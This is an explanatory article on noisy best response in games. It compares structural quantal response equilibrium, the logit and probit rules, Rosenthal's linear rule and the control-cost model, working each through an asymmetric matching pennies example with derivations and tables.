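# Noisy best response in games: control-cost, monotone structural and regular quantal response models compared

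## What is a noisy best response, and what is it meant to explain?

A noisy best response is a rule that gives every action some probability of being chosen and gives better actions a higher probability. Economists use such rules to describe how people play games in laboratory experiments, where subjects often choose an action that earns less than another available one, and where mistakes that lose little are more common than mistakes that lose a lot. The rule modifies the best response, a standard concept in game theory.

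### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the games discussed here, players choose without seeing one another's choices. A player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of the player's actions. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities of the other players' actions. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given how the others play. If two actions tie for highest, both are best responses, and so is any mixture of the two.

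In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of the others. *Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) splits this into two assumptions, that players hold correct beliefs about how their opponents behave and that they best respond to those beliefs. Models of noisy best response keep the correct beliefs but let players respond to them imperfectly.

Matching pennies is the usual test case. Two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use an asymmetric version in which one player, Row, chooses Up or Down and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell below gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

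| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

With X = 1 this is ordinary matching pennies. A larger X sweetens one outcome for Row and changes nothing for Column.

Write q for the probability of Up and p for the probability of Left. The expected payoffs are then:

- Row, Up: Xp − (1 − p) = (X + 1)p − 1
- Row, Down: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p
- Column, Left: −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q
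- Column, Right: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

In every cell of the table, one player would gain by switching actions, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Both players must mix, and a best responder mixes only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Column's two actions have equal expected payoffs when 1 − 2q = 2q − 1, which gives q = 1/2. Row's do when (X + 1)p − 1 = 1 − 2p, which gives p = 2/(X + 3).

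In the Nash equilibrium, X affects only Column's mixture, even though it is Row's payoff, because Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs do not contain X. When X rises from 1 to 9, Row still plays Up half the time, while Column cuts Left from 1/2 to 1/6, so that Up and Down both earn Row 2/3. In experiments that Jack Ochs published in 1995, however, Row players chose Up more often the more it could pay, which economists call the own-payoff effect. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) reanalyse these experiments in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*.

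### Mistakes and their cost

Noisy best response is meant to explain both the own-payoff effect and the fact that people choose inferior actions at all. Nash equilibrium gives such an action probability zero, so a single choice of it contradicts the theory, yet subjects often choose such actions. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, cite nine laboratory studies, the earliest from 1980, in which people persistently took weakly dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

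To see a mistake directly, one needs to know what the player expected the opponent to do. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked subjects for this belief before each choice in matching pennies games with six values of X. Row players took the best response to their stated belief 64% of the time and Column players 85%, and for any belief, subjects chose the better action more often than the worse one. The beliefs were noisy too. When subjects stated their belief about the same game five times without feedback, the average subject's answers spanned 23 percentage points. A model that assumes correct beliefs has to attribute all of this noise to the choice of action.

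Goeree and colleagues (2005) allow for two explanations of why people err in this way. A player may misperceive what an action is worth, as one may misjudge which of two lights is brighter. Or the player may choose well given motives the experimenter cannot observe, such as envy, altruism or a dislike of risk, and only appear to choose noisily.

The simplest way to let mistakes into a model is the tremble: with some small probability, the player picks an action at random, whatever the payoffs. Economists fitted trembles to experimental data in the early 1990s, among them Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in a 1992 study of the centipede game, in which two players take turns either seizing a growing pot or passing it on. The weakness of this approach is that it makes a mistake costing one cent just as likely as one costing ten dollars.

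Trembles also do badly on matching pennies. Suppose that each player tosses a fair coin with probability ε and otherwise does as intended, and that both know this. Column is indifferent only if Row plays Up half the time in total, which Row does by intending Up exactly half the time. Row is indifferent at X = 9 only if Column plays Left 1/6 of the time in total, which Column can do by intending Left less often than that, provided that ε is at most 1/3. Tremble rates up to 1/3 therefore leave the observed frequencies exactly at the Nash mixture, with no own-payoff effect. Above 1/3, Column cannot make Left rare enough, so Up becomes strictly better and Row's frequency of Up jumps from 1/2 to 1 − ε/2. Neither case produces a steady rise in Up as X goes from 1 to 4 to 9.

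Game theorists had meanwhile used trembles for another purpose, to discard implausible Nash equilibria. Reinhard Selten in 1975 and Roger Myerson in 1978 asked which equilibria survive if opponents make very rare mistakes. Myerson made the mistakes depend on payoffs, requiring a worse action to be far less likely than a better one. But in both theories the mistakes shrink to nothing in the limit, leaving a Nash equilibrium, so neither accounts for experimental subjects who err a third of the time.

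### From noisy choice to equilibrium

The idea that errors depend on payoffs came into economics from psychology. In perception experiments, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. They were rarely wrong when the difference was large, and did little better than guess when it was tiny. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with probability equal to its share of the total stimulus. If expected payoffs π₁ and π₂ replace the stimuli, the probability of choosing the first action is π₁/(π₁ + π₂).

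For a person alone with two lights that is a complete model. In a game the "stimulus" depends on what other people do, and they are choosing noisily too. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, have a neat example with two locations. Location 1 pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there, because crowding lowers its value; location 2 always pays 0.5. Let V be 5/3. A player who expects p = 1/2 sees payoffs of 7/6 and 1/2, and Luce's rule sends that player to location 1 with probability 0.70. The other player reasons in the same way, so the expectation of 1/2 was wrong. If both now expect 0.70, the rule gives 0.66. The only belief that reproduces itself solves

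p = (V − p) / (V − p + 0.5),

and for V = 5/3 the solution is p = 2/3. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point: put it into the rule and the same value comes out. Without this step the model would credit players with expectations that their opponents' behaviour contradicts, and that they would presumably revise with a little experience.

The fixed point can't be found by working out the Nash equilibrium and adding errors to it, as matching pennies shows. At the Nash mixture for X = 9, Column is indifferent between Left and Right. A noisy best responder plays equally good actions equally often, so Column would play Left half the time, but the Nash mixture requires Left only one time in six. As Column moves towards Left, Up becomes more profitable and Row plays it more often. This makes Left worse for Column and limits the shift, so play settles away from the Nash mixture.

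Two economists had developed most of the ideas before 1995. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave each player small private shocks to the payoffs. Each player then chooses a strictly best action, but the choice looks random to opponents, who cannot see the shocks. He wanted to make sense of mixed strategies, so he, too, let the shocks shrink towards zero. Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, kept the noise. Instead of requiring players to use only best responses, he required that the probability of an action never fall as its expected payoff rises. In his linear rule, the difference between the probabilities of two actions equals a constant t times the difference between their expected payoffs, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

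Rosenthal's rule is simple enough to solve by hand in the running example. Row's two payoffs differ by (X + 3)p − 2 and Column's by 2 − 4q, so the probabilities must satisfy

2q − 1 = t[(X + 3)p − 2] and 2p − 1 = t[2 − 4q].

The solution is

q = 1/2 + t(X − 1) / (4[1 + t²(X + 3)]),

p = 1/2 − t²(X − 1) / (2[1 + t²(X + 3)]).

Some values:

| t | Up, X = 4 | Left, X = 4 | Up, X = 9 | Left, X = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
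| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| towards infinity | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

At t = 0 payoffs do not matter, and both players choose each action half the time. As t grows without bound, play approaches the Nash mixture. *Probabilistic choice in games*, a later analysis of Rosenthal's solutions, proves in general that such a path exists. Between these extremes the own-payoff effect appears by itself, with Row playing Up more often at X = 9 than at X = 4 for every positive finite t in the table. The path is not a straight line, because Row plays Up half the time both at t = 0 and in the Nash equilibrium, but almost four times in five when moderately noisy.

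McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this into a general theory. A quantal response function takes a player's expected payoffs and returns choice probabilities. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's choice probabilities are the quantal response to the expected payoffs that everyone's probabilities create. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that an equilibrium exists and fitted the model to data from a range of experiments. In some games, the feedback between noisy players moves the equilibrium far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two people each name a sum, both receive the lower of the two, and the one who named it also collects a bonus from the other. The Nash equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum allowed, but Goeree and colleagues note in their 2005 paper that for some sizes of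 the bonus, a QRE puts almost all the probability at the top of the range.

### What a model allows in one game and in several

Three families of models share this idea but differ on where the noise comes from. Structural QRE adds random errors to payoffs. The control-cost model subtracts from payoffs a cost for choosing precisely. Regular QRE leaves the source open and requires only that the response function meet some reasonable conditions, above all that better actions be chosen more often. One can compare the models by the play each allows in a single game, and in several games when the same response function must apply to all of them.

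Rosenthal's rule illustrates the difference between these questions. Suppose that in an experiment at X = 9, Row plays Up 70% of the time and Column plays Left 40% of the time. No single t fits, because Row's equation holds only if t = 1/7 and Column's only if t = 1/4. If each player may have a separate t, the rule fits exactly. Now suppose instead that Up and Left were each played 40% of the time. No positive t would fit Row's play, because Row would be playing Up less often than Down even though Up would earn 3 and Down only 0.2.

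The behaviour a model allows in one game depends on how much its user restricts the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that structural quantal response equilibrium (QRE) without restrictions on the errors can reproduce any behaviour in any one game, so a good fit there is no evidence for the model. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, call a theory well specified for some kind of behaviour if it can generate every instance of it. A model that restricts its errors to be testable may fail this standard by excluding reasonable play.

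Using the same values of t across several games removes much of the freedom. If t stays at 1/7 for Row and 1/4 for Column when X = 4, the rule predicts Up 59% of the time and Left 46%. Suppose that subjects actually play Up 65% of the time. A researcher can fit that game perfectly by choosing new values of t, but then the response function has changed along with the payoffs, and the fitted values give no guidance about a third game. Holding t fixed, however, assumes something about people that may be false. Goeree and colleagues argue in the 2005 paper that someone who misjudges a choice between pennies by a fraction of a cent may misjudge a choice between hundreds of dollars by a quarter. A rule that works at one scale of payoffs can then fail at another.

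## How does structural QRE turn payoff errors into choice probabilities?

Rosenthal's rule assumes that better actions are more likely, and by how much. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. Economists call this version structural QRE because it derives the response function from a model of how the player decides.

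### From errors to an equilibrium

Suppose that action j has expected payoff π_j, given how the other players behave. The player compares the sums

π_j + ε_j/λ,

where ε_j is the error on action j and λ (lambda), the precision, is a positive number that sets how much the errors count. When λ is large the errors hardly matter, and when it is close to zero they swamp the payoffs. Lambda also carries units. Writing the payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every π a hundred times larger, so λ has to be a hundred times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

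Goeree and colleagues' general model requires each error to have a mean of zero, different players' errors to be independent, and each player's errors to have a joint density f, so that exact ties have probability zero. The errors on one player's actions need not be independent or identically distributed.

The player prefers action 1 to action k when ε_k is less than ε₁ + λ(π₁ − π_k). To find the probability of choosing action 1, one adds up the density over all the errors for which this holds against every rival. With three actions, and with x, y and z standing for the three errors, that is

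P₁ = ∫∫∫ f(x, y, z) dz dy dx,

where x runs over all numbers, y runs up to x + λ(π₁ − π₂), and z runs up to x + λ(π₁ − π₃). The outer integral goes through every possible error on action 1, and the inner ones collect the cases in which the other two errors are too small to overturn the choice. The same calculation for the other actions completes the quantal response function.

With two actions it gets much simpler, because only the difference ε₂ − ε₁ matters. If F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference, which gives the probability that it falls below any stated number, then

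P₁ = F(λ(π₁ − π₂)).

In the asymmetric matching pennies game, where q is the probability of Up and p the probability of Left, an equilibrium is a pair that solves

q = F(λ[(X + 3)p − 2]) and p = F(λ[2 − 4q]).

McKelvey and Palfrey's existence proof covers any finite game and any errors that meet the conditions. It uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. In matching pennies the set is the square of all pairs (q, p). Each pair determines the expected payoffs, which determine the response probabilities, and these form another pair in the square. Because the errors have a density, a small change in payoffs changes the choice probabilities only slightly, so the function is continuous.

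Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, and some games have several. Matching pennies has only one, because q rises with p in the first equation and p falls with q in the second, so the two curves can cross only once.

### Misperception or private taste

The formulas are the same whether the errors are misperceptions or tastes that the experimenter cannot see.

If the payoff errors represent players' tastes, nobody makes a mistake. Each player knows their own payoffs in full but only the distribution of everyone else's, so the game is one of incomplete information. McKelvey and Palfrey's *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that a QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of such a game. The construction is Harsanyi's, except that the payoff shocks do not shrink to zero.

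"The player" can also stand for a whole population whose members have different tastes, as in Liu and Maccheroni (2021). Their example is a government trying to predict the vaccination rate in a new pandemic from published statistics alone. It might know how health conditions are distributed across the population without knowing any particular citizen's. A choice probability of 0.7 then means that 70% of people choose that action, and no individual need choose randomly.

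Both readings imply the same choice frequencies, so data from a single session can't separate them, but their other predictions differ. A person who misjudges payoffs may choose differently when facing the same game again, and should err less if the experimenter explains the payoffs better, whereas a person with a stable taste for Up loses nothing by choosing it and will keep doing so.

Interpreting the errors as tastes suits some motives better than others. Risk aversion, for instance, lowers the value of an uncertain action by an amount that depends on how the opponent plays, but ε has the same distribution whatever the opponent does. Additive errors are therefore at best a rough approximation of risk aversion.

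Members of a population may draw their payoff errors from different distributions. Golman's *Quantal Response* studies the average response of such a population. The average keeps important regularity properties, so the model still makes testable predictions about the group. In large enough games, however, no single distribution of independent and identically distributed errors reproduces this average.

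### The logit and probit rules

To calculate choice probabilities, one has to choose a distribution for the errors. The usual choice is the type I extreme-value distribution, for which the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. EPFL lecture notes give its mean as about 0.58 and its variance as π²/6, or about 1.64. The model requires a mean of zero, but subtracting 0.58 from every error doesn't change any comparison between actions.

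Suppose the errors on all actions are independent draws from this distribution, and suppose for the moment that ε_j equals x. Action k then fails to beat action j if ε_k is less than x + λ(π_j − π_k), which has probability

exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−λ(π_j − π_k))).

Because the errors are independent, the probability that every rival fails is the product of these terms, and in a product of exponentials the exponents add. Multiplying by the density of ε_j at x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), and integrating over x gives

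P_j = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx, with S = Σ_k exp(−λ(π_j − π_k)).

The sum S runs over all actions including j itself, whose term is 1. Now substitute t = e^(−x). The integral becomes that of e^(−St) for t from 0 to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(λπ_j) turns this into the logit rule:

P_j = exp(λπ_j) / Σ_k exp(λπ_k).

Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the same formula differently, using the fact that the largest of several independent extreme-value variables also has an extreme-value distribution. A choice among many options therefore reduces to a choice between one option and the best of the rest. Luce had already obtained the formula in 1959 from axioms about choice, without assuming errors. Train (2012) recounts in *Logit* that the economist Daniel McFadden later proved that, conversely, the logit formula for choice probabilities implies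 extreme-value errors.

Normally distributed errors give the probit rule. With two actions, the difference between two independent normal errors is itself normal, so

P₁ = Φ((π₁ − π₂)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ² is the sum of the two error variances. The precision is now 1/σ. With more than two actions the probit probabilities have no simple formula, and Heckman notes that the integrals become hard to evaluate when there are many options. That is one practical reason for the popularity of logit.

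### The logit solution of matching pennies

With X = 9 and λ = 1, the logit rule makes the two equilibrium conditions

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(12p − 2))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 4q))).

We can't isolate q algebraically, but solving numerically gives q = 0.759 and p = 0.262. The log odds confirm this, up to rounding. For Row, ln(0.759/0.241) is 1.15, which matches Up's payoff advantage over Down, 12 × 0.262 − 2. For Column, ln(0.262/0.738) is −1.04, which matches 2 − 4 × 0.759. So Row plays Up about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time in the Nash equilibrium.

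Letting the players respond to each other in turn does not find the equilibrium. If both start at one half, Row responds with Up 98% of the time, Column responds to that with Left 13% of the time, Row drops to 38%, Column jumps to 61%, and the probabilities never settle. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, instead starts at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is obvious, and traces it as λ rises. The notebook *Doing statistical game theory* uses Gambit to work through McKelvey and Palfrey's examples, including Ochs's matching pennies. For X = 9, the path is as follows.

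| λ | Up | Left | Payoff of Up minus payoff of Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| towards infinity | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

As λ rises, the probability of Left falls from 1/2 to the Nash value of 1/6. The probability of Up rises to a peak of about 0.78 near λ = 0.65 and then falls, as it did under Rosenthal's linear rule. At λ = 0.1, Up is worth almost 4 more than Down (last column), but Row's choices are too noisy to take much advantage of this. As precision grows, Row responds more strongly to the payoff difference, but Column also plays Left less often, which shrinks Up's advantage. By λ = 5, Row is very sensitive to payoff differences, but Up and Down have almost the same payoff.

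The own-payoff effect appears here as well. With λ = 1, Row plays Up 50% of the time when X = 1, 64% when X = 4 and 76% when X = 9.

Logit and probit give similar results in this game. When the normal errors have the same spread as the extreme-value errors at λ = 1 (σ = 1.81), the probit equilibrium probabilities are 0.77 for Up and 0.28 for Left.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as λ grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria in every game. In almost all games, the path that starts at λ = 0 also leads to one particular Nash equilibrium, which gives theorists a way to choose when a game has several. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, so the path leads to it.

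### Why the errors need restricting

Everything so far depended on picking a sensible distribution. The general model allows others, and some of them produce absurd behaviour.

Goeree and colleagues construct a simple case with one person and two options. Option 1 pays 1, option 2 pays 2, and λ = 1. Choose any number r between 0 and 1. Let the error on option 2 always be 0, and let the error on option 1 be +2 with probability r and −2r/(1 − r) otherwise. The average error on option 1 is 2r − 2r = 0, as the model requires. But the person takes option 1 whenever its error exceeds 1, which happens with probability r. With r = 0.9, the error is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, and the person picks the worse option 90% of the time. (Strictly, the errors need a density, but smearing each value over a tiny interval takes care of that.)

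Requiring the two errors to have the same distribution does not help if they may be correlated. For example, the error on option 2 could be set by spinning a pointer on a dial marked from −10 to 10 with its ends joined, and the error on option 1 read two units further round. Each error is then equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial, so both have the same distribution, with mean zero. Yet option 1's error is larger by 2 unless the pointer lands in the last two units before the join, so the person again picks the worse option, option 1, nine times in ten.

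To answer the objection that nobody would assume errors like these, Goeree and colleagues give a case with three options, worth 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal errors that all average zero. The errors are unusual only in their variances, which are 10 for option 1 and 0.01 for the other two. The person almost never chooses option 2, because option 3 is better by 1 and the errors on both are too small to close the gap. The person chooses option 1 whenever its error exceeds about 2. Goeree and colleagues put that probability at roughly one half, which is too high, because a normal variable with mean zero and variance 10 exceeds 2 only about 26% of the time. Their conclusion still holds, since the person chooses the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never.

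The player chooses the option with the highest sum of payoff and error. An option with a highly variable error gets many very bad draws, which don't reduce its chance of being chosen because it would have lost anyway, and many very good ones, which make it win. With more noise, the ranking can reverse. Error variances of 400, 100 and 0.01 for options worth 1, 2 and 3 lead to choice frequencies of roughly 40%, 31% and 29%.

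Haile and colleagues extended this kind of construction to every pattern of play in any one game. In 2005 Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave in such non-monotone ways, so ruling out that behavior seemed to lose little.

### Interchangeable errors and monotone play

Goeree and colleagues prove that none of these cases can occur if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the actions leaves their joint density unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are interchangeable, and so are jointly normal errors with equal means, variances and correlations. The dial's two errors are not, even though they have identical distributions, because option 1's error is usually 2 above option 2's and swapping them would put it 2 below.

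If the errors are interchangeable, an action with a higher payoff is more likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff. The names of the actions then cannot matter, so permuting the payoffs permutes the choice probabilities in the same way. For example, if payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 lead to probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, then payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 must lead to 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Two actions with equal payoffs therefore have equal probabilities, since swapping them changes nothing. Raising the payoff of one of them raises its probability and lowers the other's.

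Monotone structural QRE is structural QRE with errors restricted so that play is always payoff monotone. Interchangeable errors guarantee this but are not always necessary. With two actions, the only requirement is that the difference between the errors is as likely to be positive as negative, so that F(0) = 1/2. Two independent normal errors meet this requirement even if their variances are quite different. With three or more actions, unequal variances can make play non-monotone.

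Interchangeability also causes a problem when two actions are nearly the same. Heckman presents McFadden's example of a commuter who chooses between a car and a bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses red and half blue, the logit rule treats the two colours as separate options and predicts less driving, although nothing relevant to the commuter has changed. The same happens in games. If Row in matching pennies gets a second way of playing Up, such as laying the coin with the other hand, the logit frequency of Up, counting both hands, rises from 76% to 81% when X = 9 and λ = 1.

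Econometricians handle the red-bus/blue-bus problem by letting the errors of similar options be correlated. If the two versions of Up shared one error, the duplicate would not change the total probability of Up. But the three errors would no longer be interchangeable, and play would not be monotone. For X just above 1, Row would use each version of Up about a quarter of the time and Down about half the time, although Up pays slightly more. A researcher who wants payoff monotonicity must therefore be careful about what counts as a separate action.

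*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) reports evidence that predictions based on the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed errors can be far from observed play, and proposes a much wider class of errors.

### What additive errors demand of behaviour

Adding the error to the payoff restricts behaviour in three further ways, whatever the error distribution. Goeree and colleagues derive all three from the integral for P₁.

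Translation invariance means that adding the same amount to every payoff does not change the choice probabilities. The integral contains payoffs only as differences, such as π₁ − π₂, so the added constant cancels. Someone choosing between $1 and $2 therefore errs as often as someone choosing between $101 and $102. Luce's ratio rule fails this condition. For payoffs of 7/6 and 1/2, it gives choice probabilities of 70% and 30%, but adding 10 to both payoffs changes them to about 52% and 48%. Additive errors therefore cannot produce Luce's rule.

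Symmetry of cross-effects is stranger. It says that a small rise in the payoff of action k reduces the probability of action j by exactly as much as the same rise in the payoff of j reduces the probability of k:

∂P_j/∂π_k = ∂P_k/∂π_j.

To see why, consider the errors that leave the player almost indifferent between j and k, with both preferred to everything else. Adding a cent to k's payoff switches the choice from j to k for errors just on the j side of the indifference line, and adding a cent to j's payoff does the reverse for errors just on the k side. Both effects depend on the density of errors along that line, so they are equal.

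A shorter derivation uses the average value of the highest sum, W = E max_j(π_j + ε_j/λ). Raising π_k by a cent raises the highest sum by a cent if the player chooses k and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so ∂W/∂π_k = P_k. The symmetry follows because the order of second derivatives doesn't matter. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) traces the relation ∂W/∂π_k = P_k to work by Williams and by Daly and Zachary in the late 1970s. *Integrability and Identification in Multinomial Choice Models* (2019) calls the symmetry "Slutsky symmetry", after a similar condition on consumer demand.

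Under the logit rule, the effect of action k's payoff on P_j and the effect of action j's payoff on P_k both equal −λP_jP_k. For example, payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 with λ = 1 give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Raising the third payoff by 0.01 lowers the first action's probability by about 0.06 percentage points, and raising the first payoff by 0.01 lowers the third action's probability by the same amount. That is a loss of two-thirds of one per cent of the first action's frequency, but less than a tenth of one per cent of the third's. It is hard to think of a psychological reason why the two effects should be equal in percentage points, and an experimenter would be unlikely to notice if they were not.

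Strong substitutability requires, first, that improving one action makes every other action less likely. Improving action k lowers the upper limit on its error in the integral for P_j, so j wins in fewer cases. With three or more actions, strong substitutability also restricts the effects of combined changes. An improvement in action 2 takes less from action 1 if action 3 is already attractive, because some of the choices that would have moved to action 2 have already gone to action 3. Each derivative of P_j with respect to another rival's payoff removes one integral and brings in a factor of −λ, leaving an integral of a density, which cannot be negative. The signs of the successive derivatives therefore alternate.

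With two actions, the three properties require only that P₁ = F(λ(π₁ − π₂)) for some nondecreasing function F. They do not imply monotonicity, since the player who takes the worse option 90% of the time satisfies all three. Goeree and colleagues also object that the properties come from adding errors to payoffs, not from any economic principle. People should choose an action more often when it improves, but Goeree and colleagues see no reason why they should then choose every other action less often.

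## How does the control-cost model derive noise from the cost of precision?

Players in the control-cost model know what each action is worth but still sometimes take a bad one, because ruling that out would take too much effort, much as a typist who wanted no errors would have to type very slowly. Their mistakes don't come from misjudged payoffs or hidden tastes. Van Damme (1991), in *Control Costs*, developed the model from an idea of Selten's. Like Selten and Myerson in their work on trembles, he wanted to find out which Nash equilibria survive when the control cost is close to zero. With a cost of ordinary size, the model describes noisy play.

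### The player's problem

The player chooses the probabilities directly. Given the expected payoffs π₁, …, π_n, the player picks p₁, …, p_n to maximise

Σ_j π_j p_j − Σ_j f(p_j).

The first sum is the expected payoff and the second is the control cost. The function f is strictly decreasing and strictly convex, with f(0) = ∞ and f(1) = 0. Making an action less likely therefore raises its control cost, and each further reduction of the same size raises it by more. Because f(0) is infinite, the player gives every action a positive probability. The total control cost is lowest when all probabilities are equal, so a player who makes no effort chooses uniformly at random.

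Suppose the player shifts a sliver of probability from action k to action j. Per unit shifted, the expected payoff changes by π_j − π_k and the cost by f′(p_j) − f′(p_k). At the optimum neither this shift nor its reverse can help, so

π_j − π_k = f′(p_j) − f′(p_k).

This first-order condition holds for every pair of actions, since the infinite cost at 0 keeps all the probabilities positive. Most of the model's properties follow from it:

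- The solution is unique. Expected payoff is linear in the probabilities and the cost is strictly convex, so if two plans were equally good, their average would beat both.
- Play is payoff monotone. A convex f has an increasing f′, so the action with the higher payoff has the higher probability, and equal payoffs mean equal probabilities.
- Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, because only differences appear. This is the translation invariance that additive errors also imply.

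The condition also means that π_j − f′(p_j) equals the same number, μ, for every action. Each probability therefore depends only on the action's own payoff and on μ, which takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising one action's payoff raises μ, which makes every other action less likely.

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities solve this problem given the payoffs that the other players' probabilities produce. The probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs, so the fixed-point argument that McKelvey and Palfrey used for payoff errors also proves that an equilibrium exists here. According to Velez and Brown, van Damme proved that if the costs shrink to zero, equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria.

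### A logarithmic cost in matching pennies

A simple function that meets all the conditions is f(p) = −c ln p, where c > 0 sets the price of control. Harsanyi used it in 1973, in a different paper from the one on disturbed payoffs. Its derivative is −c/p, so the first-order condition becomes

π_j − π_k = c(1/p_k − 1/p_j).

With two actions this is a quadratic equation. Writing x for (π₁ − π₂)/c, the solution is

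p₁ = 1/2 + (√(x² + 4) − 2) / (2x),

and p₁ = 1/2 when x = 0.

In asymmetric matching pennies with X = 9 and c = 1, q (the probability of Up) and p (the probability of Left) must satisfy

12p − 2 = 1/(1 − q) − 1/q and 2 − 4q = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p.

The solution is q = 0.746 and p = 0.384. Row does not play more precisely because the added control cost would exceed the added payoff. Up is worth 2.84 and Down 0.23, so playing each half the time earns 1.53 on average. Compared with that, playing Up 75% of the time earns 0.64 more and adds 0.28 to the control cost, for a net gain of 0.36. Playing Up 90% of the time earns 1.04 more but adds 1.02 to the control cost, for a net gain of only 0.02.

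Changing c traces out a path, as changing λ does for the logit rule.

| c | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| towards 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

As c increases, the frequency of Up again rises from one half to a peak of about 0.76 near c = 0.6, then returns to one half. The own-payoff effect also appears. With c = 1, Row plays Up 50% of the time at X = 1, 63% at X = 4 and 75% at X = 9.

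### The entropy cost and the logit rule

Now let f(p) = (1/λ) p ln p. Summed over the actions and with its sign reversed, p ln p is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how random it is, so this player pays for being less random. The derivative is (ln p + 1)/λ, and the first-order condition becomes

π_j − π_k = (1/λ) ln(p_j/p_k), or p_j/p_k = exp(λ(π_j − π_k)).

Since the probabilities sum to 1, this is the logit rule. A player with this control cost behaves exactly like one whose payoffs carry extreme-value errors, so the logit solution of matching pennies also applies here.

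The entropy cost narrowly fails van Damme's conditions. One problem is that p ln p decreases only until p is about 0.37 and then rises. This doesn't affect play, because *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that adding a constant and a multiple of p to the cost leaves choices unchanged, since the probabilities always sum to 1. The function (p ln p − p + 1)/λ therefore produces the same play, and it decreases all the way to 0 at p = 1. But no such addition makes the cost infinite at p = 0, where this version equals 1/λ. Every action still has a positive probability because the slope of the cost goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so putting a small enough probability on even a terrible action reduces the control cost by more than it reduces the expected payoff. Fudenberg and colleagues' definition of a cost function requires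 this infinite slope but not an infinite cost.

With a quadratic cost, p²/(2t), the first-order condition is p_j − p_k = t(π_j − π_k), which is Rosenthal's linear rule. Actions with low enough payoffs are played with probability zero.

The three costs differ mainly in how quickly mistakes disappear as the payoff lost by making them grows. The table shows how often a player with two actions takes the worse one. The parameters are set so that the three rules agree for very small payoff differences.

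| Payoff difference | Logarithmic, c = 1 | Entropy, λ = 0.5 | Quadratic, t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 37.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | below 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 |

With the logarithmic control cost, once mistakes are large enough, one that loses ten times as much is about ten times as rare. Either this pattern or the logit pattern is defensible. A subject who has misread the instructions may well make a mistake that loses 100 units one time in a hundred, but under the logit rule with λ = 0.5 even a single such choice would be nearly impossible.

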